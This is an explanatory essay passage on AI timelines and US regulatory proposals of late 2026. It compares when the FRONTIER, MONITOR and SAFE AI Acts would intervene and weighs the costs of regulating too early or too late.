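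Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", that waiting for a clear signal would not work. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two others in the room ignored it. In Yudkowsky's account, people often already know about the smoke, and a fire alarm matters because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

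He added that even the inventors of a technology may not realize how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. These cases show that a technology can arrive soon even when an expert expects it to take decades. They don't show that experts usually overestimate the wait, and many forecasts about AI have been too short.

ChatGPT did serve as a limited alarm. Researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 years closer within fourteen months, and governments began to discuss regulation. People could see that AI had become important, but they still disagreed about how near the last stage was. When OpenAI's president announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, there was no general agreement that he was right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky on this point, and have written that people may not know whether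 someone has built AGI even afterwards. They propose watching for specific abilities in specific industries instead, and are turning their agent leaderboard into an early warning system.

### Timing in the US bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when the government would step in.

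| Proposal | Main checks | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluators, no binding federal safety standards | When evaluations reveal a danger |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluators and a license | Before a company releases a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards | Before a company uses a model internally |

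The choice between regulating AI at release and regulating its internal use reflects the dispute about AI's stage. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so on their view a check before release comes in time. In "AI 2027", the decisive acceleration happens inside a company, with models the public has never seen. A law that applied only at release would not cover it. The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would let officials limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of its research.

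Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the act at the beginning of 2027, the main rules would begin in mid-2028, which is also Kokotajlo's April median forecast for the automated coder. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would become 32 times as long during those 18 months. If AI followed a slow path like electricity's, the same delay would hardly matter.

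The White House has set a shorter schedule. Its SI Force gave leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Capitol Releases quoted Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom in support of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. He argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that independent verifiers would adapt better. That may be true, but verifiers also need time to hire staff and develop tests.

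### The costs of acting too early and too late

Strict early rules could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Licensing requirements and bans on publishing model weights would leave a few companies in control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would worsen inequality, weaken everyone else's defenses and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. Their argument concerns rules based on hypothetical superintelligence and, as the law review site Jotwell notes, does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

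Regulating electricity after accidents had happened worked fairly well. In October 1889, a lineman was electrocuted among the overhead wires of a Manhattan street while crowds watched. Public anger helped the city overcome the electric companies' court challenges and cut down dangerous lines. Each accident killed few people, and officials could learn from it before the next. The same approach would fail if a single accident were too large to recover from, or if the technology changed faster than officials could respond.

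A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Let p be the chance that dangerous AI arrives before slower measures would be ready. Early action costs C, prevents damage D if the danger is real, and causes additional harm R if it is not. Acting early is worthwhile if

pD > C + (1 − p)R

Suppose C is 1 and D is 50. If early rules do no additional harm, a chance p above 2% justifies them. If they concentrate power and R is 5, the threshold rises to about 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because nobody has a sound basis for estimating p, and published estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. But policymakers still have to choose without an estimate, and waiting is also a bet that p is low.

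Some measures are worth taking under either view. The joint statement supports outside audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for rapid AI progress made in secret. These measures cost relatively little and would also help officials estimate p.

The hardest choices concern measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other. Publishing the weights of powerful models spreads defensive tools if AI is a normal technology, but if it is not, nobody can take the weights back. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Both their approach and an emergency power to halt a model depend on someone recognizing in time that circumstances have changed.
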